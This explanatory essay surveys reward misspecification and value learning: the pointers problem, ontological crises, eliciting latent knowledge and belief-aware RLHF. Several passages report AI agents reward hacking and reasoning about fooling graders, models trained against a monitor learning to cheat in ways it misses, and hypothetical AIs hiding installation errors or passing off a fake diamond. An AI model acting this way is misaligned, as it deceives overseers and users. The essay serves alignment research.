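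The problem has continued in newer models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard tools. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes break instructions against cheating even while referring to them. It also cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale. The original researcher took this to mean that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

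Most of these cases involve test programs rather than reward models trained on human comparisons. METR's tests also gave the models no reward, so any link to training is an inference. But with a learned reward too, if a real solution and a fake one get the same score, training favours whichever is easier to produce, even if the policy can tell them apart. A policy can therefore have a detailed concept of what its users want and still learn to act against it.

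### Which remedies supply the missing information?

The most common remedy is a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. The penalty doesn't teach the reward model the missing concept, and it helps only if the starting model already behaves acceptably and the harmful behaviour is rare. In the best-of-n example, a policy that wrote only repetitive answers would have a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, so a penalty could outweigh the extra reward for writing them. If one in 100 of the starting model's answers were repetitive, the divergence would be only 4.6, and a penalty weak enough to allow useful changes might allow this one too. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence.

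"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping in its experiments. The penalty made training settle sooner, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

Early stopping requires someone to know when to stop. In the √a + √b example, the best time is when a reaches 0.7, but this can't be worked out from a reward that depends only on a, so people have to check the system's behaviour as it changes. Those checks supply new information, but only enough to choose a stopping point. The formulas can help with planning, and Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). However, developers would still have to estimate the constants, and Aouad and colleagues found their own best stopping points by looking at the gold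 reward. Even stopping at the ideal time gives only 1.38 in the example, compared with the 1.41 possible with a complete reward.

A more targeted approach is to stop the robot from changing anything that the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in reward is then a gain in people's utility, provided the reward matches that utility when the omitted attributes stay at their starting values. In the example, b would stay at 0.3 and the robot would finish at the peak. But the robot must be able to detect changes in b, so the concept has to exist somewhere in the system even though the reward doesn't use it. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

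New feedback on the optimised behaviour can supply the information the reward model was missing. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this for language models, with training alternating with new comparisons, as in robotics research. The new comparisons are especially useful because optimisation has broken the correlation between the proxy and the concept. For example, if the policy has learned to write long, inaccurate answers, people will reject them.

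How much this helps depends on what the reward model can represent. The length-only model gave length a weight of 0.99 when the long answer was accurate in 80% of pairs. If the optimised policy produces pairs in which the long answer is accurate only 20% of the time, retraining on those pairs changes the weight to −0.99, and the next policy gets rewarded for short answers, accurate or not. Each round corrects the last proxy, but the model still can't represent accuracy. If developers train the encoder as well, the same comparisons strongly favour learning a feature for accuracy. Retraining doesn't help in either case if the raters can't recognise inaccurate answers.

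Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated feedback. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The benefit can't keep growing with k forever. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model during training using feedback from the policy, and reports better results on dialogue and summarisation than the methods it was compared with. Such updates can make a reward model more accurate on the policy's latest answers, but they can add a value that people had not yet expressed only if people judge those answers too.

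Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeatedly changing the reward can lead to steady improvement under certain conditions. At each step, the person rewards the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources used. The robot must not waste resources, and it must move slowly enough for her to keep up. In the example, she would stop rewarding a at (0.7, 0.3) and start rewarding b, because a little more b is now worth more than a little more a. The robot would then move towards (0.5, 0.5). She has to notice that b matters and put it into the reward, which a missing concept prevents. Ensembles don't do this for her, because reward models that lack the same concept make the same error.

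When the policy already has the concept, developers can try to use it, for example by asking a language model to monitor for cheating and penalising whatever it flags. That adds information to the reward, but only about cheating that the monitor recognises. The monitor's flags become another proxy for what the user would object to, which optimisation can also exploit. METR cites evidence that strong training against a monitor teaches models to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring program so that the cheating no longer earns a high score.

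## What if people value things that exist only in their own picture of the world?

A robot's distance from a person exists whether or not the reward model has a feature for it, so developers can in principle add that feature. But some things people value may exist only in their picture of the world, and a machine's more accurate picture may contain nothing that matches them. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that most human values depend on latent variables, such as a stranger's happiness, which people infer but never observe directly.

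### Ranking pictures of worlds

Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a distant country. She would much prefer a world without it, but she can look at only a few pictures, and most show nothing unusual. If she sees mass graves, it is probably in a picture of a news broadcast.

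| World | What the pictures show | How she ranks it | How good it is by her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genocide | Nothing wrong | High | High |
| Unreported genocide | Nothing wrong | High | Low |
| Reported genocide | Mass graves in the news | Low | Low |

A reward model fitted to her rankings gives an unreported genocide as high a score as no genocide. If suppressing the news is easier than preventing the killing, a system optimised to maximise that score will suppress the news.

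Wentworth models the person as choosing actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of her utility u, where X is all the variables in her model of the world. Her choices reveal only the expectation. If she thinks that each of two worlds has a 1% chance of containing a hidden genocide, she will rank them equally, however strongly she feels about genocide. But she cares about u(X) itself. She wants people to be safe, and convincing her that they are would not protect them.

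This assumes that u(X) has a definite value, but it may not. Wentworth's other example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, her utility depends on a variable that corresponds to nothing. A machine could keep using her model, ghosts included, and make worse predictions, or it could use a better model in which her utility may be undefined. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, her variables correspond to in the world or in another model of it, and what "correspond" should mean.

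Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't avoid the problem. She would have to predict their consequences, and she might lack the concepts to understand some actions at all, just as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Watching her behaviour reveals even less about some of her values. She may care about the happiness of people she will never affect, but none of her choices depends on it.

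### Three separate difficulties

These examples involve difficulties that need different remedies:

| Difficulty | Example | What more feedback can do |
|---|---|---|
| No matching variable exists | The happiness of ghosts | It can't locate the variable, but it may show what she would want instead |
| A matching variable exists, but feedback doesn't pick it out | The distant genocide | It helps if the judge gets evidence that separates the variable from its proxies |
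| The person's own concept breaks down | A moral code built on belief in ghosts | It records her reaction, which she may not trust herself |

Earlier sections dealt mainly with the second difficulty, where the encoder has a correct feature to learn. In the other two, such a feature may not exist. Wentworth expects at least some concepts, such as trees, to have a match, in line with the natural abstraction hypothesis.

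If ghosts don't exist, nobody can make them unhappy, and an AI that lit incense for them would waste a little effort but do no harm. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) gives a harder version of the example, in which nearly everyone in a society tries to please their ancestors' ghosts and justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives that way. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might keep all her other values and drop only the explanation. She might instead abandon every value she had explained by ghosts, keeping little more than physical pleasure and beauty. Or she might try to work out which values she would have held anyway.

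An AI could try to predict which of these she would do and treat that as her answer. Demski replies that she may not trust her own reaction, and may want to know how she would respond if she were wiser. Real values, though, rarely depend on a single belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will usually go on protecting her family, because she also loves them. Losing one belief is therefore unlikely to destroy all of a person's values, but it's still unclear what should happen to the values that did depend on it.

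### When the machine's model is more detailed

Demski's other example is depression, which people have good reason to care about. According to Demski, many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, not a single underlying condition. Suppose people could only think of it as a single condition, while an AI tracked each problem separately and had no variable for depression as a whole. The AI should be able to treat depression better than people can, but it could instead try to convince people that depression had been cured, or fall back on their crude model and treat it badly.

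According to Demski, Wentworth thinks the AI should translate people's values into its own model as faithfully as possible. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and wants a method that fails gracefully when there isn't one. He proposes instead that the AI pursue people's values using models that track what they care about, according to their own beliefs. Someone can defer to an expert psychiatrist's judgement about depression without understanding the theory behind it, because she believes that judgement is better than her own. In the same way, she might come to trust an AI's estimates over her own.

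She needs to believe that the AI's estimates correlate with the truth. If developers trained the AI's estimates to correlate with hers instead, the AI could succeed by fooling her. Demski's proposal explains what it means to help someone whose concepts are cruder than the AI's, but it relies on her being able to tell a trustworthy AI from one that only seems trustworthy.

A robot controlled by a language model can pass someone the butter without a definition of butter in terms of atoms, which is good evidence that machines can have usable versions of everyday concepts. That doesn't solve the problem, because developers still have to make the reward depend on those concepts, and human feedback doesn't reliably do this. The butter example also provides little evidence about actions that nobody has had reason to describe.

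### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same problem arises when a single agent changes its view of what the world contains. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) says an agent has an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

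An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which don't change when its theories do. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the outside world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate its sensors.

He instead looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U is the utility function on the old states, the translated utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If the map is probabilistic, the agent averages U over the old states that s might correspond to.

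To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. If the agent uses these maps to translate a new state into the old model, works out an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. An algorithm adjusts the maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured in KL divergence.

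De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows the best map from ten runs with random starting points. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

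| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly, but the other does not, because old square 2 was both second from the left and third from the right, and in the longer corridor those are different squares. The map gives them values of 1 and 0.50, but nothing in the goal before translation supports that ratio. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

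The method also does not handle goals well when they concern things missing from the new model, such as ghosts. Suppose the old model has two states, "happy ghost" and "unhappy ghost", and the new model has only one. Any map must give that one state a fixed probability of being "happy ghost", so every action has the same translated value. The goal then no longer affects what the agent does, even if its owner would have wanted to replace it with another goal.

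De Blanc presents this as a first attempt. It covers only small models with a fixed set of sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post considers the pointers problem very similar to de Blanc's, except that the translation is between a person and an AI. The reviewer suggests starting with a loose model that leaves many details open, and allowing only more detailed theories that come with a map back to it. Values defined on the loose model would then apply under every theory the agent might adopt. This avoids the need to find a map after the crisis, but someone has to choose a loose model that the truth will fit.

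### Model splintering

The two versions of "old square 2" are a simple case of what Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering, in which a concept that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a more detailed one. In the 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, he places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes much smaller changes. A concept may have one clear extension to the new situation, several, or a mix of the two.

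Death is an example from medicine. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's heartbeat and brain function almost always stopped within minutes of each other, so people could treat being alive as a single property worth protecting. Let H be 1 if the heart is beating and B be 1 if the brain is working. Then any reward of the form

R = αH + (1 − α)B

gives 1 to the living and 0 to the dead in all the old cases, whatever the value of α. A patient on a ventilator can have a beating heart and no brain function, and this patient gets a reward of α. The old judgements say nothing about what α should be.

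More generally, let q be the map that drops from a detailed description s the details the old model lacked. An extension R\* of the old reward R must satisfy R\*(s) = R(q(s)) wherever the old model applied. The reward splinters if several natural extensions satisfy this but disagree about new cases.

Mathematically, this resembles a proxy feature that always coincides with the valued concept in training. But the raters in the length example knew they cared about accuracy, so their choice in one pair with a short, accurate answer would have revealed it. Someone who has never separated heartbeat from brain function may not know which she values. Asking her can still help, but she may have to form a view before she can report one. Splintering may therefore leave both the person and the reward model uncertain, while distribution shift can break a proxy without changing anyone's concepts.

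### Two reporters with the same training answers

Even when a person's concepts are clear and a model contains the relevant information, training may fail to connect the two. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks identical on camera.

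The predictor must represent the swap in some form to forecast the picture correctly. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal features to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple scenarios where people are sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* extracts the predictor's inferences about the diamond and puts them into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to estimate what a person who saw them would believe.

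| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training) | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly carries it off (training) | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| An undetectable fake replaces it (later) | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss, and more scenarios of the same kind cannot separate them. Any mistakes in the human labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. In an earlier section, such mistakes led a learner to prefer "what raters believe" over "what is true". Here, training may produce the wrong reporter even if the labels contain no mistakes.

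The predictor's greater knowledge doesn't help unless the reporter uses it. It can make matters worse, because a predictor that understands more forms of tampering lets the AI find plans that people would misjudge. If the AI chooses plans based on the human simulator's answers, it gets the same reward for protecting the diamond as for replacing it with a convincing fake.

### Attempts to separate them

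Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get labels that would favour the direct translator. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. If the operator exploits one of a hundred possible software faults, the observers may not think of it, but the operator can supply the correct label. A reporter that copies the observers then makes errors. But a more thorough human simulator could check all hundred faults and answer correctly. It would fail only later, when the AI tampered in a way that relied on physics no human understood.

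Developers could also use AI assistants to help people learn that physics. But gradient descent may discover things with less computation than any process people can follow, so the predictor could still be ahead when both use the same amount. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might have no variable for "diamond", and people would then no longer know how to label the scenarios. The ontology mismatch that Wentworth and Demski describe would then affect both reporters.

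De Blanc's method doesn't obviously solve this either. Suppose the person's model has only the states "diamond there" and "diamond gone", while the machine's also has "replaced by a fake". Because both models must predict the same camera picture, the map will tend to count the fake as "diamond there". If her model does include fakes, the map can separate them from real diamonds only if the two behave differently, for example in a jeweller's test. *Prizes for ELK proposals* similarly warns that a search for any map from the machine's model to the person's may find the human simulator.

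Developers could also change the training to favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels. For example, they could reward a reporter whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary as required without revealing what the predictor had inferred.

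These are thought experiments, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, and direct translation could turn out to be easier to learn in practice. In later work on the problem, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and they identify questions about variables hidden from the human as particularly difficult.

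### Is a rough translation good enough?

A practical reply is that values need to carry over only well enough for the decisions at hand. People manage without a theory of what happiness or a table ultimately is. Wentworth himself points out that someone choosing between actions doesn't have to evaluate the whole world. If her utility is a sum f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … and her decision affects only X₃, she needs to compare only the values of f₃(X₃). A translation that covers X₃ is then enough, even if it fails for ghosts.

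Christiano and colleagues likewise limit themselves to "narrow" questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and suggest that answering these may be enough to use AI safely. Demski suggests that an AI might follow policies people expect to turn out well, without a full translation of their concepts.

The reply works in the corridor because an agent that wants to reach the right end doesn't need to know which old square the new middle one corresponds to. It also works for most patients, since the choice of α matters only for those who have a heartbeat or brain function but not both.

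It works less well under strong optimisation, because the optimiser affects which decisions arise. Suppose the two reporters disagree only about the rare plans that replace the diamond with a perfect fake. The human simulator is then almost always good enough on a random plan. But suppose also that the honest plans all carry some visible risk of theft, while the fake looks completely safe. A large enough search will almost certainly include a swap, just as best-of-n sampling found the rare repetitive answers in the previous section. The human simulator will rank the swap first, so the AI will carry out a plan on which the translation fails.

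A more cautious AI could keep several extensions of the old values, act freely where they agree, and consult people where they don't. This suits the case of the patient on the ventilator, since people can think about it and their considered answer has some authority. But consulting people wouldn't solve the vault case, because a person looking at the same video would give the human simulator's answer. She would need new evidence, such as a jeweller's report, and the AI might have tampered with that too as part of its plan.

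## When can values be recovered although human and machine use different concepts?

Developers can recover a person's values from her feedback under three conditions, even if she and the machine use different concepts. The developers must know what she believed when she gave the feedback, her beliefs must have been varied enough, and the machine's features must be able to express both her values and those beliefs. Researchers have proved this for simplified settings, but finding out what a real person believed is much harder.

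### The hand that seemed to grasp a ball

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

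The raters knew what grasping was and valued it. They approved of these videos because they thought they were seeing a grasp, but their approval trained the reward model to reward what the hand had actually done.

Developers could change how they interpret the feedback instead of adding white lines to change what the raters see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out this idea mathematically. If a rater believed that the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is good evidence that she values grasping. Developers should therefore treat her approval as a judgment of the grasp she believed she saw, and reward real grasps.

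### What standard training learns instead

Lang and colleagues start with a person who sees only part of what an AI does. Let s be everything that happens, O(s) the part she sees, and G(s) the value of s to her. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. She judges what she sees by its expected value,

Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over every s that she considers possible,

and she compares two observations using the Bradley-Terry model with these expected values as rewards. Standard RLHF ignores her beliefs and treats her choices as judgements of s itself. With unlimited data, it gives s the expected value of O(s), up to a constant.

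In the paper's main example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose that she takes a log without errors to mean a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of a hidden failure:

| What happens | What she sees | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | No error | 4 | 2.5 |
| It fails and the AI hides the error | No error | −2 | 2.5 |
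| It fails openly | An error | −1 | −1 |

When an installation fails, hiding the error makes things worse for her by 1 point but raises the reward by 3.5.

The learned reward overestimates a hidden failure by 4.5 points and underestimates a success by 1.5. Lang and colleagues prove that optimisation exploits at least one of these two kinds of error. The policy with the highest learned reward has more learned reward and less true value than the policy with the highest true value, provided neither is best by both measures. Learned reward minus true value is therefore larger for the first policy, which can happen only if the learned reward overestimates that policy's behaviour more, underestimates it less, or both.

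Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for a policy that looks better than it is because the human evaluator overestimates it more than the policy it is compared with. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. *Overjustification* means accepting a worse outcome to make a good impression, as when the AI fills its output with long logs to show that it did the work.

Neither problem would arise if she knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Her expected values would then be right on average, even if she saw nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training also keeps changing the AI's behaviour.

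### Correcting for her beliefs

Suppose the developers do know her beliefs. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so fix an open failure at −1. If a success is worth a and a hidden failure is worth h, her judgement of the clean log tells the developers that

0.75a + 0.25h = 2.5.

The true values, a = 4 and h = −2, fit this equation. The values a = 2 and h = 4 also fit, but they would make a hidden failure better than a success.

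A different kind of log can settle the question. Suppose she doesn't care about the log itself, and some clean logs also include a test result that raises her confidence in success to 95%. She judges these logs to be worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 2 = 3.7. Only a = 4 and h = −2 fit both judgements.

This depends on knowing her beliefs accurately. If the developers thought the test result had lowered her confidence to 70%, they would calculate that a success is worth −3.5 and a hidden failure 20.5. An AI trained on those values would cause failures and hide them.

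Lang and colleagues prove that feedback interpreted in this way determines the value of each behaviour up to a constant and a set of alternatives that they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity vanishes in some cases, but in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their experiments, which they describe as a proof of concept, show that modelling what the person can see can improve performance.

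### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe a person's beliefs by the features she thinks a behaviour has, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. This description also covers someone who sees everything but can't understand it.

They use the following symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ξ | A complete behaviour of the AI |
| o | An observation that the person judges |
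| λ(ξ) | The true strength of each of her features in ξ |
| ε(o) | The strength she believes each feature to have when she sees o |
| R | How much she values one unit of each feature |
| V | The set of possible R that the developers allow, given what they already know about her |
| Λ | The matrix that turns R into the value of every behaviour, Λ(R)(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R |
| E | The matrix that turns R into her rating of every observation, E(R)(o) = ε(o) · R |

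For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that she can give each observation a numerical rating. Her ratings are E(R). The developers want Λ(R), and they know everything in the table except R.

Suppose that R and R′ both fit all her ratings. Then E(R′ − R) = 0, which means that the difference R′ − R belongs to the kernel of E, written ker E. The kernel contains every change to her values that would leave all her ratings the same. The ambiguity that remains after feedback is

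Λ(ker E ∩ V).

We find it by applying Λ to the changes that lie in both ker E and V, which shows how they would alter the value of each behaviour. If they alter none of these values, her ratings determine the value of everything the AI could do.

Prior knowledge helps by making V smaller. In one of Lang and Forré's invented examples, a child rates stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Determining the child's four values would normally take at least four ratings, but three are enough here because the developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

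### An unnoticed vulnerability

Another of their examples concerns an evaluator who rates computer programs. Her ratings are based on assumed values of −10 for security vulnerabilities, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity. The table shows how strong she believes each feature to be.

| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
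| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |

Program 4 does contain a vulnerability, but she misses it. In program 5 she notices one.

Suppose she has rated only the first four programs. Her rating of program 4 shows that she values validity at 4, and from the other three ratings we can then work out that she values syntax errors at −2 and simplicity at 1. But she never believed that any of the four contained a vulnerability, so the value she places on vulnerabilities could be −10, 0 or +10 without changing any rating. A reward learned from these ratings could therefore favour vulnerable code.

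The developers can work out how much she dislikes the vulnerability from her rating of program 5. Validity contributes 4 to the total of −6, so the vulnerability must be worth −10. They can then correct her rating of program 4 from 4 to its true value of −6, but only because they know that she missed the vulnerability there. If they had only the first four ratings and wrongly assumed that she noticed it, they would have concluded that she didn't mind vulnerabilities.

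In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that she has attributed to some behaviour. For example, a valid program with one vulnerability and one syntax error has the features (1, 1, 0, 1), which equal the list for program 5 plus the list for program 1 minus the list for program 4. Its value must therefore be −6 + 2 − 4 = −8, although she has never rated such a program.

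This works even if her beliefs are false. If she wrongly thought a safe program had a vulnerability, her low rating would be just as informative. Similarly, approval of a fake grasp can reveal how much a rater values a real one. But if nobody ever believes a certain defect is present, developers can't learn from further ratings how bad people would think it was, unless they already know something about its value.

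Comparisons give a weaker guarantee than ratings because they leave a constant unknown. That constant is harmless if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every behaviour and every observation. In large models, the strengths of the internal features generally don't, and Lang and Forré leave it to experiments to determine how much this matters.

### Using the machine's features in place of hers

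So far the developers have needed a full list of the person's features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that the machine's own features can replace the person's under a condition called *covering*. This condition requires that, for every set of values the person might have, there are weights on the machine's features that give every behaviour the same value and every observation the same rating as the person's features do.

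A linear translation from the machine's features to hers is enough to ensure this, provided that it works for beliefs as well as for facts. Let λ_m(ξ) be the machine's features for a behaviour, and ε_m(o) its features for what she believes on seeing o. The translation is a matrix Ψ for which

Ψλ_m(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε_m(o) = ε(o).

If her values are R, the weights ΨᵀR on the machine's features give ξ the same value she does, because λ_m(ξ) · ΨᵀR = Ψλ_m(ξ) · R = λ(ξ) · R. The same calculation works for ε. Nobody has to find Ψ, because the proof requires only that it exists.

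Suppose the machine has separate features for memory errors and injection flaws but no single feature for vulnerabilities. The evaluator doesn't distinguish the two, so Ψ adds them together. The machine's features cover hers, and her value of −10 for a vulnerability becomes −10 for each of the machine's two features.

However, covering alone doesn't determine her values. If the vulnerability in program 5 was a memory error, her rating shows that memory errors are worth −10 but leaves injection flaws undetermined. A machine with finer distinctions than hers may need more feedback, because it doesn't know which distinctions she ignores. The covering model must therefore leave no ambiguity of its own. When it leaves none, any weights that reproduce her ratings also give the correct value of every behaviour. (Claim 4 of Theorem 3.2, which states this, prints her observed ratings G_O where its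 proof gives the true values G.)

Developers can sometimes remove the extra ambiguity by assuming that the human evaluator ignores certain distinctions. Lang and Forré show this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator values pressing the button. Watching from below, she can see which columns the hand and the button are in and whether the hand presses, but not their rows. She also knows that the hand and the button start in opposite corners.

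In one sequence, the hand seems to stay still for a step, then moves into the button's column and presses. The hand may have changed rows during the first step, so she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it pressed the button and rates the sequence 1/3. Other sequences show that pressing anywhere else is worth nothing to her, so pressing the button must be worth 1.

A learner that treats each position separately can't reach this conclusion. It could add 1 to the value of pressing in one position and subtract 1 from the value of pressing in its top-to-bottom mirror image, and none of her ratings would change, because she always considers the two equally likely. The ambiguity disappears if the developers assume she doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected. The example also assumes that only presses can have value.

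### What goes wrong without covering

Covering can fail because the machine lacks one of the person's concepts. Suppose it has features for syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but none for vulnerabilities. Programs 4 and 5 then have identical features, so no weights can reproduce her ratings of 4 and −6. If the developers choose the weights that minimise the squared error over all five programs, syntax errors get +1.33 and validity gets −0.76, so the missing concept has reversed the signs of both weights.

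In that case the poor fit is at least a warning. With only the first four programs, the machine could fit every rating perfectly without having any concept of vulnerabilities.

Covering also fails if the machine has all her concepts but misrepresents her beliefs, as standard RLHF does when it assumes that she sees what the machine sees. A linear head with a correct feature for vulnerabilities would then receive the same features for programs 4 and 5 but ratings of 4 and −6. The best fit to all five ratings gives a vulnerability a value of −5, half the correct value. If she noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the value would shrink to −1.

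A more capable encoder may do worse, because the reward model can then learn what the human rater believes instead of what is true. It fits both ratings exactly by penalising only the vulnerabilities she would notice. Lang and Forré point out that standard training in such a case recovers her observed ratings and not her values.

### A proposal for language models

In practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the machine's features from the internal activations of a very capable pretrained model. The model must be capable because, for example, one that can't distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones can't supply the concept of a correct proof. Lang and Forré hope that a suitable translation exists, partly because researchers have found interpretable features with sparse autoencoders.

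The developers would first fit a linear reward head to the person's ratings, using features that represent what she believed. They would then attach the same head to the original model, which takes the complete behaviour as input, and use the resulting scores to train the AI.

Representing her beliefs is the most speculative step. Lang and Forré offer three ideas:

- If she lacks information but not skill, give the model only what she saw. For the robot hand, this would mean fitting the head to features of the camera images and later applying it to features of the hand's full position.
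- If she also lacks skill, prompt the model to think about the material as a typical human evaluator would, or fine-tune it to do so.
- Use an earlier version of the model from partway through its training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as she does.

Each idea could fail. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal features in the same way. An earlier version of a model may have different blind spots than a person does.

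Giving the model only what she saw can also make her ratings ambiguous. Suppose the model has one feature for "the hand has grasped the ball" and another for "this looks like a grasp on camera". If the model receives only camera images, the two features may always rise and fall together, so her ratings fit either one, as with the two reporters. Once the model receives the hand's full position, only a head that relies on the first feature gives fake grasps a low score.

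Lang and Forré do not test the proposal in their paper. They recommend starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers know. In a small environment, researchers could then calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether it predicts the results.

### When the person lacks a concept that the machine has

An evaluator who misses a vulnerability is wrong about what the AI has done. People can also be wrong about what they themselves could do, which misleads a machine that learns from their behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes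 to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this mistake because it assumes that people plan with a correct picture of their surroundings. Rane and colleagues instead infer Alice's values and her picture of the city together. They call her picture a *construal*, a simplified version of a problem that people use to save effort. If ζ is the path she takes, R her values and T̃ her construal, then

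P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

For each combination of values and construal, the learner calculates how likely the person's path would be and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability.

Suppose an observer watches three of Alice's trips. On one, she can reach both the bakery and the restaurant by ordinary streets, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, she can reach the bakery only through unlocked buildings, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

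| Her favourite | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.950 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.050 |

An observer who assumes that she knows compares only the two "Yes" rows and becomes 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts with all four combinations equally likely becomes 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

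Most of the evidence about Alice's preference comes from the trip with two accessible options, much as most of the evaluator's evidence came from program 5. Without that trip, the second observer would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at only 35%. If Alice doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, the other two trips give no evidence of her preference, because she thought she had no choice.

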